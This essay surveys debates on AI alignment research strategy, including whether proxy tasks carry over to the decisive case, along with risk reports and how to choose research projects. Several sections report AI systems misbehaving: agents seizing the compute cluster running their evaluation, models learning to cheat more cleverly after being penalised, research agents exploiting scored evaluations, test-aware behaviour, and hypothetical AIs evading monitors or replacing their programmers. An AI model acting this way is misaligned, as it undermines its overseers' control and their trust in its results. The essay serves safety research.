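Researchers can fix many flawed proxies by changing the test or the data. But some argue that no fix would be enough, because nobody can rehearse the decisive case, the first time an AI system could seize control if it tried. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the best-known version in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. He and Nate Soares made a similar case for general readers in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

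The argument has four premises:

1. Developers have to work out their methods on systems whose failures people can survive.
2. The methods then have to work on systems whose failures people could not survive.
3. The two situations differ in ways that break methods.
4. Once systems are that dangerous, nobody can correct the first failure.

If all four are true, success on proxy tasks is weak evidence of how the decisive case will go. Yudkowsky expects that people would solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He would accept a powerful system with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing a billion people, but he thinks current methods will miss even that low standard on the first critical try.

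### Learning from failures that people survive

Developers have to start with tasks where failure is survivable, but people disagree about how much they can learn from those tasks. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano accepts that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he complains that Yudkowsky often treats this as if it meant that nobody can learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano thinks people can learn a lot. For example, researchers have toy models of alignment failures, and standards for interpretability that they cannot yet meet.

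Christiano also sees a serious obstacle. In most fields, people find out that an idea is wrong when the things they build with it don't work. AI companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it or shows them which analogies are right. He thinks this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but not so much harder for science.

John Wentworth is more pessimistic about what people can learn from survivable failures. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), he argues that the usual engineering method of trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it can fail even with weak systems if people don't notice the problems. Suppose a software company pays its developers to reduce the number of error messages on a manager's dashboard. The developers stop reporting errors, so the number falls, but customers still have the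 same problems. Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same flaw, because it trains away the faults that raters notice and favours the ones they overlook.

People may also not know what to look for. In another of Wentworth's examples, an AI designs a cheap fusion generator that people can build in a garage. The generator works as promised, but nobody thinks to ask whether it is easy to turn into a bomb. More tests of its power output would not lead anyone to ask.

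Wentworth concludes that research should concentrate on futures where this process fails, since people probably survive in the others anyway. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the process works in 70 per cent of possible futures, and that 5 per cent of those and 60 per cent of the rest end in catastrophe. Then 84 per cent of the catastrophes happen where the process fails.

This is a good reason to study hidden failures, but it leaves out cases where the process partly works. Feedback can be better or worse, and researchers can improve it, for instance by studying a goal they planted themselves instead of one that arose by accident. People can also fail to use the feedback they have. A company in a hurry might release a model with faults it knew about and could have fixed.

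The dispute continues over corrigible AI, meaning AI that lets people correct it or shut it down. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) responds to Wentworth by asking whether developers could start with a somewhat powerful AI, mostly under control, and carefully improve it until it was fully corrigible. Its author nevertheless thinks trying to build a corrigible superintelligence would be reckless and would probably fail.

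### Why developers can't stop at weak systems

Yudkowsky argues that developers can't avoid having to align dangerous systems by using only weak ones, because somebody else would build a dangerous one. He guesses that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. The leader would therefore have to use its AI for something drastic enough to stop them. His deliberately exaggerated example is destroying all of the world's GPUs, the chips on which AI runs. An AI that could do this would itself be dangerous, and he thinks no weak, safe system could do enough to stop the other developers.

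Christiano thinks it is a mistake to look for a single decisive act. Aligned systems could reduce the danger gradually, by advancing alignment research and by showing convincingly what unaligned AI might do. He also expects AI to become useful for alignment research well before it is catastrophically dangerous. He thinks that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it should be able to speed up alignment research greatly.

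If Christiano is right, methods developed on today's proxy tasks only have to work on somewhat stronger systems, rather than on a superintelligence, because the stronger systems can then help develop the next methods. In 2026, AI agents beat human researchers at weak-to-strong supervision. This is early evidence that such help is possible, though the agents also cheated and relied on a score that a program could calculate. Christiano himself says that help from AI does not remove the problem, since AI may not solve alignment if people can't.

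### Gradual growth and a new situation

An AI's abilities can improve gradually while its situation changes suddenly. A prisoner who digs a few inches of tunnel every night can't escape until the last night. Similarly, AI could get steadily better at hacking and persuasion until one day an attempt to take over would succeed.

Yudkowsky expects AI capability to jump, and he expects a jump to break many safeguards at once. He compares this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had more surviving children, and for a long time human behaviour served that purpose fairly well. Then technology, including contraception, developed much faster than humans could evolve in response.

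Christiano thinks sharp jumps are unlikely. He also thinks evolution is a weak analogy for training, because developers can shape training deliberately, and he prefers to compare it with animal breeding. He thinks people bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely have those traits across the current range of human behaviour, though breeding might stop working far beyond that range.

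They also disagree about how AI will come to do very difficult things. Yudkowsky argues that developers cannot train an AI through a thousand failed attempts at a world-changing project, so its ability and alignment would both have to carry over from much easier work. Christiano expects AI systems to learn smaller tasks with quick feedback and then combine those abilities in large projects, at first with many people involved. He also expects developers to keep training them as capability grows, so that alignment never has to carry over from a weak system to a very strong one in a single step.

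Gradual growth in capability therefore weakens the premise that differences between systems will break methods, because developers can find and repair faults at each step. It also makes survivable failures more useful, because each generation resembles the next. But the AI's situation still changes. Even if the last step in capability is small, the AI may have an opportunity that no earlier system had, and if the method fails then, nobody can repair it.

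Yudkowsky's example of the decisive case is an AI that has a real option to replace its programmers and sees little to gain from waiting another month. An AI would seriously consider this option only once it expected to win. Researchers can set up a toy version of the choice, but he expects that training an AI to reject the option there would only patch its thinking in places, and that the patches would fail in a superintelligence.

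A simple calculation shows why a good record may not help much. Suppose a safety method has worked on n generations of models in a row, and researchers knew nothing about its reliability beforehand. If the next generation is the same kind of trial, Laplace's rule of succession gives the chance that the method works again as (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that is 92 per cent. Now let d be the chance that the next generation faces a new kind of situation, and q the chance that the method would work there:

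P(works) = (1 − d) × (n + 1)/(n + 2) + d × q

If the chance that the new situation differs in a way that matters (d) is 50 per cent, and the chance that the method would work there anyway (q) is 20 per cent, then ten successes on the present task give a 56 per cent chance that the method will work in the new situation. A hundred successes give just under 60 per cent, and no number can raise it above 60. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate what Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about. More successes of the same kind can't settle the matter, so researchers need evidence that the new situation is less different than it seems, or that the method would work there anyway.

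### Producing future problems early

One way to get such evidence is to produce the problems of the decisive case in advance. Yudkowsky says that researchers would have to predict all the problems that will appear later, produce them early, and find solutions that still work when the real problems arrive. He also gives a rough argument that many problems will come late. If deceptive alignment, one of these problems, appears at a typical time, about half of the problems will appear only after it does.

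Christiano replies that people can study this kind of deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, they won't notice the other problems, but they would die even if they did. If they solve it, they can study the others. So he thinks it doesn't much change the overall chance of success if the other problems appear late. His argument holds only if people still have time to study those problems before a system is able to take over.

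Evaluation awareness is a partial test of this disagreement. According to Google DeepMind, researchers had predicted for many years that models would behave differently in tests, but before 2025 they had seen little more than models remarking that a question looked like a test. The predicted change in behavior then appeared in Claude Sonnet 4.5, when researchers could still study it safely. Both the prediction and the early appearance support Christiano, but the solutions so far are only partial. People can also count only the problems that have already appeared, so one early case is weak evidence of how many will appear late.

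Researchers can also imitate part of the future situation by restricting themselves. To prepare for interpreting a superhuman AI whose outputs they could not judge, they could let a weaker model read a current model's outputs but not read them themselves, as DeepMind suggests. This reproduces the overseers' inability to judge the AI's outputs, but not the AI's opportunity to take over.

DeepMind thinks it is usually best to wait when the available proxies are very poor. It gives the example of detecting deception in a model that reasons in lists of numbers instead of words, where proxies are poor because nobody yet knows what such models will look like. Waiting makes sense if the problem will appear well before it becomes dangerous, so this approach depends on AI capabilities growing gradually.

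### If future AI is built differently

Future systems might also work quite differently from today's. DeepMind points out that anyone who expects this should be less excited about almost all experimental safety research, not just its own. This shows how much research would lose value, but gives no reason to think the work will carry over. DeepMind's better argument is that if dangerous AI arrives soon, the first such systems will probably resemble current language models. It also thinks that studying the most advanced systems available is a fairly robust strategy, since researchers can switch to new systems as the technology changes.

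Researchers who expect a new kind of AI could prefer questions that have stayed relevant across many designs. One such question is how networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. But DeepMind warns that it is hard to predict what will transfer, even from basic science.

This addresses the worry about how AI is built, but not the worry about the change in its situation. An AI built just like today's could still become able to take over, and then face a choice it had never faced before.

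### Whether the first failure has to be final

Yudkowsky expects no second try because he thinks a sufficiently capable misaligned AI could kill everyone at about the same moment. Christiano agrees that AI might permanently disempower people in an abrupt coup. But he thinks it very unlikely that one overwhelmingly powerful system will appear in a world otherwise like today's, because weaker systems would by then have killed people in more ordinary ways or radically advanced human research. He also doubts that an AI could hide its abilities while it waited, because developers constantly train systems to do impressive things and so should see slightly less capable systems first.

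If so, people should see survivable failures that resemble a takeover before they face a real one. Christiano (2026), in the lecture series *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that they already have. In an incident involving Hugging Face, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the cluster of computers running their evaluation. He thinks this unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would. The main differences were that the agents did not see people as obstacles and did not want to take over completely.

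The incident is good evidence that failures can give a warning. Whether people can learn enough from it depends on whether those missing aims would also appear in a mild form first. The lessons also may not lead to a fix. According to Christiano, models that developers penalise for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, which is what happened with Wentworth's dashboard.

Christiano now sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. If developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he would put the chance of a takeover at about 50 per cent. He can hold this view without accepting Yudkowsky's argument, because he can believe that experiments teach a lot and still fear that people won't have time to do enough of them. In 2022, he already thought there might be only a few years between weak AI and very strong AI.

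Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, has similar concerns about time. Mother Jones quotes her as saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. According to a comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, AI might also improve predictably until it can do research on its own, then advance quickly to superintelligence. It would then be hard to stop at the systems Christiano hopes will help, which can do research but aren't yet much more competent than people.

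### Redwood's three reasons

Yudkowsky welcomed Redwood Research's injury task, so he doesn't treat his argument as a reason to reject every proxy. Redwood had conceded from the start that the "grown-up version" of its problem would have many difficulties that the current one lacked, but it gave three reasons to work on the current version anyway.

One argument for Redwood's work was that its techniques might be early steps toward the techniques people eventually use. This requires each method to grow fairly continuously out of the one before. OpenAI's use of models to find failures and train on them has the same general structure as Redwood's attacks, but this doesn't show that Redwood's work helped OpenAI develop it.

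Redwood also hoped to provide baselines, simple methods to compare with more elaborate ones. This is the hardest of its reasons to dispute, because even if adversarial training would fail in the decisive case, researchers need to know whether an elaborate method does any better on a task they can study. But a baseline can mislead them if the elaborate method's advantage appears only in more capable models.

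The third reason was to keep worst-case guarantees available as systems grew more powerful. Redwood expected to update its techniques repeatedly to use new possibilities and patch new problems, so its plan already assumes that methods will break. OpenAI says its tests need similar maintenance, because an environment that looked realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

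Maintenance works well for gradual growth, but it protects much less against the change in situation, because developers would have to repair the method before seeing it fail. Redwood's plan also had to build on a worst-case guarantee for the models of 2021, which its classifier never provided.

### When risk is low because models are weak

In August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as "low". Its previous rating was "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about cybersecurity. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), examines the company's case for the new rating.

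Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They found Anthropic's report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly lightweight because it relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

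If models have been safe mostly because their capabilities are weak, then the absence of a catastrophe so far is very little evidence that they are aligned. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe in a year is one in a thousand with well-aligned models, and one in a hundred with badly aligned models that are too weak to do much. The probability of a year without a catastrophe is then 99.9 per cent with the well-aligned models and 99 per cent with the badly aligned ones. After such a year, someone who had thought the two cases equally likely would raise their belief in good alignment from 50 per cent to only 50.2 per cent.

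Deliberate misbehaviour by current models is more informative because it shows that training failed to give them the aims their developers wanted, even if they are too weak to do much damage.

Limited capability stops being a reason for confidence as models improve. Anthropic argues in its risk report that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, but it has to make that argument again for each new model. It also argues that its experience with earlier models makes severe, pervasive misalignment unlikely in the current ones. This second argument is reasonable while each generation is much like the last, but much weaker for the first model that could take over. If the July 2026 models had already passed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, as METR thinks plausible, the first model capable of takeover may not be far off.

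Researchers would then need direct evidence of alignment, and they lack good ways to get it. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) states that no settled methods exist for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on them.

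METR's finding is also encouraging, because if the risk was low due to the models being weak, researchers could still run experiments on them and survive the failures. Proxy tasks are most useful under those conditions, even though researchers can't determine from the results what a stronger model would do.

### What should change people's minds

People who share Yudkowsky's view should become more optimistic if methods keep working when models gain new opportunities. For example, developers could train a model not to evade its monitors while it is still too weak to evade them. They could then apply the same method, unchanged, to the first model that can reliably evade its monitors, in a setting where an escape would do little harm. If this worked for several abilities, and researchers had predicted the results, it would be evidence that a new opportunity doesn't necessarily break a method.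 The evidence would not be conclusive, because a model planning a takeover might ignore small opportunities and wait for a large one.

People who share Christiano's view should become more pessimistic about experiments if a serious problem appears in a strong model without a milder version in weaker ones, if capability jumps suddenly across many fields, or if repairs repeatedly hide misbehaviour instead of removing it. There is already some evidence of such repairs in the models that learned to cheat more cleverly. Anthropic's audits also failed to reveal the misalignment behind the break-ins of 2026, which is a bad sign for anyone who relies on finding problems in the laboratory.

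Before the next generation of models is ready, both sides could write down which safety methods they expect to fail on it, and how. These predictions would be more useful evidence than another year without a catastrophe or a higher score on a test that models may recognise, neither of which should change either side's views much. They could also test a complaint from each side. Christiano complained in 2022 that Yudkowsky had not made enough concrete predictions over the previous ten years, and thought that many would have been wrong if he had. Yudkowsky thinks that the field could not recognise real progress if it happened.

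## Deciding which proxy task to work on

People who agree about how much present experiments can teach still have to choose between them, because one proxy task can occupy a small team for months. A rough way to compare projects is to estimate the value of each per month of work:

value per month = p × c × W / T

Here p is the chance that the team solves the proxy task, and c is the chance that a solution to it carries over to the target problem. W is the value of a solution that does carry over, and T is the project's length in months. Suppose project A is an easy task that only loosely resembles the target problem, and project B is a hard task that resembles it closely. The numbers are invented, and W is 1 for both projects.

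| Project | Chance of solving it (p) | Chance of carrying over (c) | Months (T) | Value per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.015 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.40 | 4 | 0.020 |
| A, with twice the carry-over | 0.6 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.030 |

On the initial estimates, B is the better choice, even though it takes twice as long and will probably fail. But if the team decides that A's chance of carrying over is 10 per cent instead of 5, A is 50 per cent better than B. The two projects are equal when that chance is about 6.7 per cent, and nobody can estimate it to within two percentage points. So the team can't use the formula to choose between projects with similar scores. It is more useful for rejecting projects in which one factor is almost zero, and for finding the estimate that most needs improving, which is usually c.

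A proxy task may provide useful experience even if its method doesn't carry over. In a public Q&A in October 2021, Redwood Research said it did not expect to be able to apply the process from its injury task to the problems it really cared about. It hoped to gain a baseline and practical experience, such as how to build tools for human attackers. In the formula, c is then close to zero for the method and much higher for the experience, but the experience is worth less.

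A solution's value also depends on whether AI companies would use it. Redwood assumed that a company adopts a safety technique when the pressure to do so exceeds the inconvenience, and it saw its own work as a way to reduce that inconvenience. It guessed that perhaps 30 per cent of the risk of AI accidents came from cases where people had more or less solved alignment in time but the companies didn't use the solution. If that is roughly right, a fairly good method that is easy to use could be more valuable than a better one that companies find too inconvenient to adopt.

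### What a failure teaches, and who else would do the work

The formula so far gives a failed project no value. If a failure teaches something worth L, the value per month becomes

(p × c × W + (1 − p) × L) / T

If L is the same for both projects, it adds the same amount to each, because B fails twice as often but takes twice as long. The order changes only if one project's failures are more informative than the other's. If a failure on A is worth 0.03 and a failure on B is worth nothing, A rises to 0.021 and overtakes B.

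Redwood said in 2021 that a well-executed project might still be helpful if it failed, and that it would most clearly count as a failure if the team could have known ahead of time why it would fail. Dan H, one of the critics who found the injury project's outcome unsurprising, in effect argues that Redwood could have known this. If so, Redwood should have expected to learn less from a failure, since people learn little from a result they could have predicted.

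Dan H also pointed out that researchers at Meta and elsewhere were already collecting examples that fooled text models before Redwood began. A team adds less by working on a problem that others would solve in time anyway, so the value of its work should be multiplied by 1 − h, where h is the chance that they would. If h is 50 per cent for A and 10 per cent for B, A is worth 0.0075 a month and B 0.018. This slightly understates the value, because a second team may finish sooner or catch the first team's mistakes.

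Redwood wanted to do work that "wouldn't have happened elsewhere". It had in mind theorists' proposals that would take a lot of tedious effort to get working and that companies had little reason to attempt. But it expected companies to become much more interested in getting models to use the models' existing knowledge, because better products would depend on it.

### Finding out quickly whether a project will fail

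After a team starts a project, it can still improve its choice by first doing the steps that give the most information per unit of time, as Steinhardt (2018) recommends in *Research as a stochastic decision process*. Many researchers begin with the easy steps, which feels productive, but if a hard step then turns out to be impossible, they have to throw the easy work away. Starting with the hardest step can also be a mistake, because some steps are hard only in that they take a long time.

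Suppose a project needs two steps. The easy one takes half an hour and succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and the hard one takes four hours and succeeds 40 per cent of the time. If the easy step comes first and fails, the researcher saves four hours, so the expected saving is 0.1 × 240 = 24 minutes. If the hard step comes first, the expected saving is 0.6 × 30 = 18 minutes. So it is better to start with the easy step.

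That calculation assumes that a researcher discovers a failure only at the end of a step. Steinhardt also considers the case where a failure may come to light at any moment during the step. The rate at which failures appear is then

λ = −ln(s) / t

where s is the chance that the step succeeds and t is how long it takes. The easy step has a rate of 0.21 per hour and the hard step 0.23, so now the hard step should come first, by a small margin. This version is easier to use when there are many steps, because a researcher only has to sort them by λ. Such numbers are always rough, and the method matters most when the rates differ by a factor of ten or more.

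Researchers can often learn about a step without completing it. Before preparing a large dataset, for example, a researcher can download a few thousand examples and read some of them. Steinhardt advises doing this for every risky part of a project before carrying out any part in full. A team can also "cheat" on a component, such as by giving the system correct answers it would not have in real use. If the whole system performs badly even then, there is no point in building the real component.

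The riskiest step in working on a proxy task is usually carrying the solution over to the target problem, and teams tend to leave it until last. They can't test directly whether a method will work on the target problem, but they can check for some reasons it might not, for instance by seeing whether a larger model removes the failure or whether a useless method passes. Suppose a two-week check on project B would catch half of the cases in which its solution would not carry over, and would never raise a false alarm. The team would then go ahead 70 per cent of the time, and the project would take an average of 0.5 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.3 months. Its expected value would still be 0.08, so its value per month would rise from 0.020 to 0.024.

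A failed experiment is easy to overinterpret. Steinhardt warns that someone who tries an approach once has perhaps tested a thousandth of the ways to carry it out. Finding out why the attempt failed is more useful, because the same cause may rule out many other attempts or suggest a way around the problem. An adviser on Redwood's later experiments with simpler tasks thought the team had spent weeks stuck on a difficulty already known from the literature, and should have been able to give up the experiments after one or two months.

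### From a theory of change to a task

To find a proxy task for a focused project, the Google DeepMind interpretability team starts with a theory of change, an account of how the work could help the development of powerful AI go well. Next it picks a North Star, and then a proxy task on a current model. One theory of change can lead to different tasks. Someone who wants to catch a scheming AI might choose uncovering hidden goals as their North Star, and practise on a model with a planted goal. Or they might choose detecting deception, and test whether a detector flags when a model lies about having faked its test results. The second option takes more preparation, because the researchers first have to find natural examples and show that they involve deception.

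Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang completed a focused project under the team's supervision. Their theory of change was that developers need more control over what a model learns from further training. Training data sometimes contains a misleading cue that nobody can realistically remove, such as hints from which a capable model can tell it is being trained. Their North Star was therefore to control what a model learns from data that still contains such a cue. For their proxy task, they tried to stop a model from learning a misleading cue that appeared in every training example, without changing the data.

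Several methods failed. One of them removed the unwanted concept from the gradients, the signals that determine how training adjusts the network. The method that worked removed the concept from the network's activations while it trained. For a single direction u of length 1 that represents the concept, this means replacing the activations h with

h′ = h − (h · u)u

so that nothing is left along u and the model can't improve its answers by relying on it. Among other things, this prevented emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, begins to behave badly in general. The researchers changed their methods and datasets along the way, but the theory of change stayed the same. Its weak point as a guide to future models is that somebody has to find the right directions first, and a model's knowledge that it is in training may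 be harder to locate.

Exploratory projects start from curiosity. In *How I select alignment research projects*, Ethan Perez distinguishes between working down from a problem and working up from a technique or observation that looks promising. Google DeepMind advises curious researchers to start with a setting that resembles future systems in important ways, such as real cases of misbehaviour or models that reason at length. It holds toy models and specially constructed ones to a higher standard because researchers can easily spend months on quirks that other models don't share.

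The DeepMind team tries to learn within two weeks whether a research direction is working. Researchers can follow their curiosity during that time, but every few days they stop to ask what they have found. At the end, they look for a proxy task that would confirm their findings. If they can't find one, they may extend the time limit once or move on. The team accepts that some areas need longer, and that a researcher can spend two weeks on one approach to a difficult problem and then two on another.

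Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin, also under the team's supervision, studied what a model learns when developers train it to reason. They compared a reasoning model with the model it came from, one token at a time, and found that the two mostly matched. The large differences came at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. The original model could also backtrack fairly well when given the "Wait", which suggested that it already had the skill but couldn't tell when to use it.

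To test the idea, they built a hybrid in which the original model wrote the answer and the reasoning model only signalled when to backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. They chose this test after forming the hypothesis, which Google DeepMind considers acceptable. The hybrid could have failed, so its success is real evidence, though the evidence would be stronger if the result held for other models.

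In both kinds of project, the team tries the simplest methods first, including steering, changing the prompt and reading the model's reasoning. It develops a new technique only if these fail. This fits Steinhardt's rule, because an afternoon of changing prompts can rule out an explanation that a new technique would take months to test. DeepMind gives this advice even to people who chose a problem because they thought it needed an advanced method, since they may be wrong about that.

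DeepMind's advice to wait when the available proxies are very poor also fits the formula. Suppose a solution found today has a 5 per cent chance of carrying over, and one found next year, on models that show the problem more clearly, would have a 25 per cent chance. If both would take the same effort, waiting is better unless next year's solution has more than an 80 per cent chance of coming too late. In the meantime, the team can work on something else.

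### Whether researchers should follow their curiosity

The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks this way of choosing projects leads people away from the most valuable work. In a comment under Google DeepMind's post, he argued that important scientific contributions often come from open-ended curiosity, and that it is nearly impossible to give in advance a theory of change for a great breakthrough. Newton and Darwin, for example, could hardly have predicted how their theories would affect the world, especially before they had developed them.

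These examples show that nobody could have estimated c or W for Newton's mechanics, but not that curiosity is a good way to choose projects on average. Newton also spent many years on alchemy, with as much curiosity, and produced almost nothing useful. People seldom mention that work as an example.

Rohin Shah, first author of DeepMind's safety plan, replied to Ngo that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from incremental work. Shah thinks methods such as monitoring a model's reasoning could make the difference between a catastrophe and no catastrophe, though perhaps nobody would know this beforehand. Ngo wants more work that would let people know in advance. He thinks incremental engineering relies on luck, and he is unsure whether much of it does more good than harm. Another commenter made the same complaint about curiosity, which until recently was the main force behind AI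 progress.

Google DeepMind concedes that undirected research may produce the most important insights, and its team disagrees about how much of it to do. It argues that researchers already do more of this work than its value justifies because they enjoy it, so the next person to join the field should probably do something more practical. That argument depends on how many people are doing each kind of work, which the team finds hard to judge.

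Some evidence comes from other sciences. *Exploit or Explore?*, an economic study of structural-biology labs, used simulations to estimate that the labs would have produced substantially less, with fewer citations, if they had not explored. The benefit came from learning where to put their resources, so the result supports trying things out to see what works, which DeepMind also recommends. It is weaker support for pursuing a question for years without checking whether it leads anywhere.

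Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, replied to DeepMind's post four days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). Gao defends the attempt to understand neural networks completely. He argues that when two explanations of a model's behaviour predict the same outputs, such as that it is scheming or only confused, researchers have to look at the mechanism to tell which is right. He also argues that understanding carries over better than a fix nobody can explain, because someone who knows why a method works has a better idea of which changes would break it.

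Gao agrees that research needs feedback but thinks ambitious work already has it. For example, researchers can test whether a small circuit inside a network produces a certain behaviour by disabling everything outside the circuit and seeing whether the behaviour remains. The circuit researchers found for one simple behaviour in 2022 had more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons, though the comparison isn't quite fair because the team trains special networks to be easy to interpret. Every existing technique still scores exactly zero on the strictest measures Gao knows of.

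In the formula, Gao accepts a low p in return for a high c and W. A commenter under Gao's post doubted that p is above zero, because an AI absorbs so much of the world's detail that no person could understand all of it. The commenter added that if the goal is only to understand a model well enough to trust some answers about it, the work is not so different from the pragmatic kind. The commenter still wanted people to do the work, because much of it seemed likely to apply to very different systems.

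A discovery in 2026 strengthened the case for curiosity. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire spent months studying individual neurons and concluded that researchers had misread the main evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. When positive and negative activity were counted separately in a preliminary study of Qwen3-32B, an open model, roughly 90 per cent of the neurons had one main function. Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* (2026) calls this an important update but some of the excitement overdone, since the 90 per cent isn't directly comparable with earlier, much lower figures. If the finding holds, p is higher for ambitious projects than many people thought. No one has yet shown that the finding helps with a safety problem.

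Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic falls between these positions. According to Google DeepMind, Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful as a guide, and is wary of focusing on them too much. One of Lindsey's students, Christina Lu, led a project that began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot plays. The researchers spent a month or two without a clear goal before they found a direction in the model's activity that seemed to represent this character. That gave them a task, which was to test whether strengthening the direction made the model harder to jailbreak without making it less capable.

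DeepMind uses the experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5's evaluation awareness to illustrate a focused project, but even that experiment began when Lindsey's team wondered what would happen if they made the model think it was in real use. So the orderly path from theory of change to proxy task is partly a way to describe good projects afterwards. DeepMind thinks Lindsey's team can work with fewer rules because, unlike most researchers, it has unusually good judgement and is among the first to see inside each new Claude model, where there is nearly always something interesting to find.

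In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the team had moved away from its long-term plan to understand networks fully, toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It changed largely because Anthropic now needs people to investigate real misbehaviour, and because models do more of their thinking without writing it down. The team still does some basic science. Urgent problems had made W higher for practical work, so even people who agree with Ngo about how discoveries happen have a reason to change priorities.

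### When agents can solve whatever a program can score

Automated research changes which project is best. Agents outdid human researchers in the experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, and each cost about $22 an hour. On any task that a program can score, agents reduce T and raise p. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimise without exploiting flaws in the evaluations.

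Suppose agents can finish either project within days, so most of the time goes into people designing the task. A takes one month to design and B takes three, and the agents raise the chance of success to 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B. A is then worth 0.9 × 0.05 / 1 = 0.045 a month and B is worth 0.6 × 0.4 / 3 = 0.080. B's lead has grown from a third to more than three-quarters. So when agents can solve tasks quickly, it makes sense to spend much longer making the task resemble the target problem.

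However, c also tends to fall as more agents work on a task, because they find flaws in it that a few human attempts would have missed. Limiting how often agents can check their scores doesn't help much. Wen and colleagues found that a limit prevented cheating only at about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. With any practical limit, the agents planned their submissions more carefully and used the same tricks. A designer should therefore consider whether a high score would still be informative after thousands of attempts.

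Agents can also improve the estimates used in the formula. A researcher can give them a fixed amount of computing power to try a direction, then use how far they get to estimate p roughly. The agents record every failed attempt, including those people would never publish, which makes failures more useful to whoever tries next. In development runs, Wen and colleagues found that agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps. When agents could choose their own steps, they tested an idea's premise with quick, small experiments before starting a full training run, much as Steinhardt recommends.

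People seem to add less by suggesting methods. Chen and colleagues' agents did no better when they started from experienced researchers' ideas. But the agents were working on failures that public benchmarks already measured. Chen and colleagues contrast these failures with problems such as getting a model to reveal what it knows, where no program can check whether a method has worked. They cite Bowkis and colleagues, who argue that automated researchers could be dangerous on such problems because people may not notice the agents' mistakes.

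This difference may also affect whether safety research keeps up with capabilities research. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will become ten times faster before safety research does, because they have clearer feedback and depend more on engineering than on new insights. The forecast is based on about a week's thought and a very uncertain model. The paper recommends that safety researchers build benchmarks and model organisms now, so that agents have something to work on.

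An estimate of who else would do the work should also include AI agents. If agents will be able to solve a task cheaply next year, a person who works on it this year mostly just gets the answer sooner. That can still be worthwhile if developers need the answer to use those agents safely, or if the work teaches people how to design better tasks. Agents' future abilities are also hard to predict, so it would be unwise for everyone to abandon work that looks easy to automate.

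Companies will be tempted to have agents design the proxy tasks as well, but people would have to judge those designs themselves, because no program can score how well a new task represents the future control problem. If they approved a flawed task, agents could produce hundreds of methods that scored well on it, and nobody could tell from the scores that anything was wrong.
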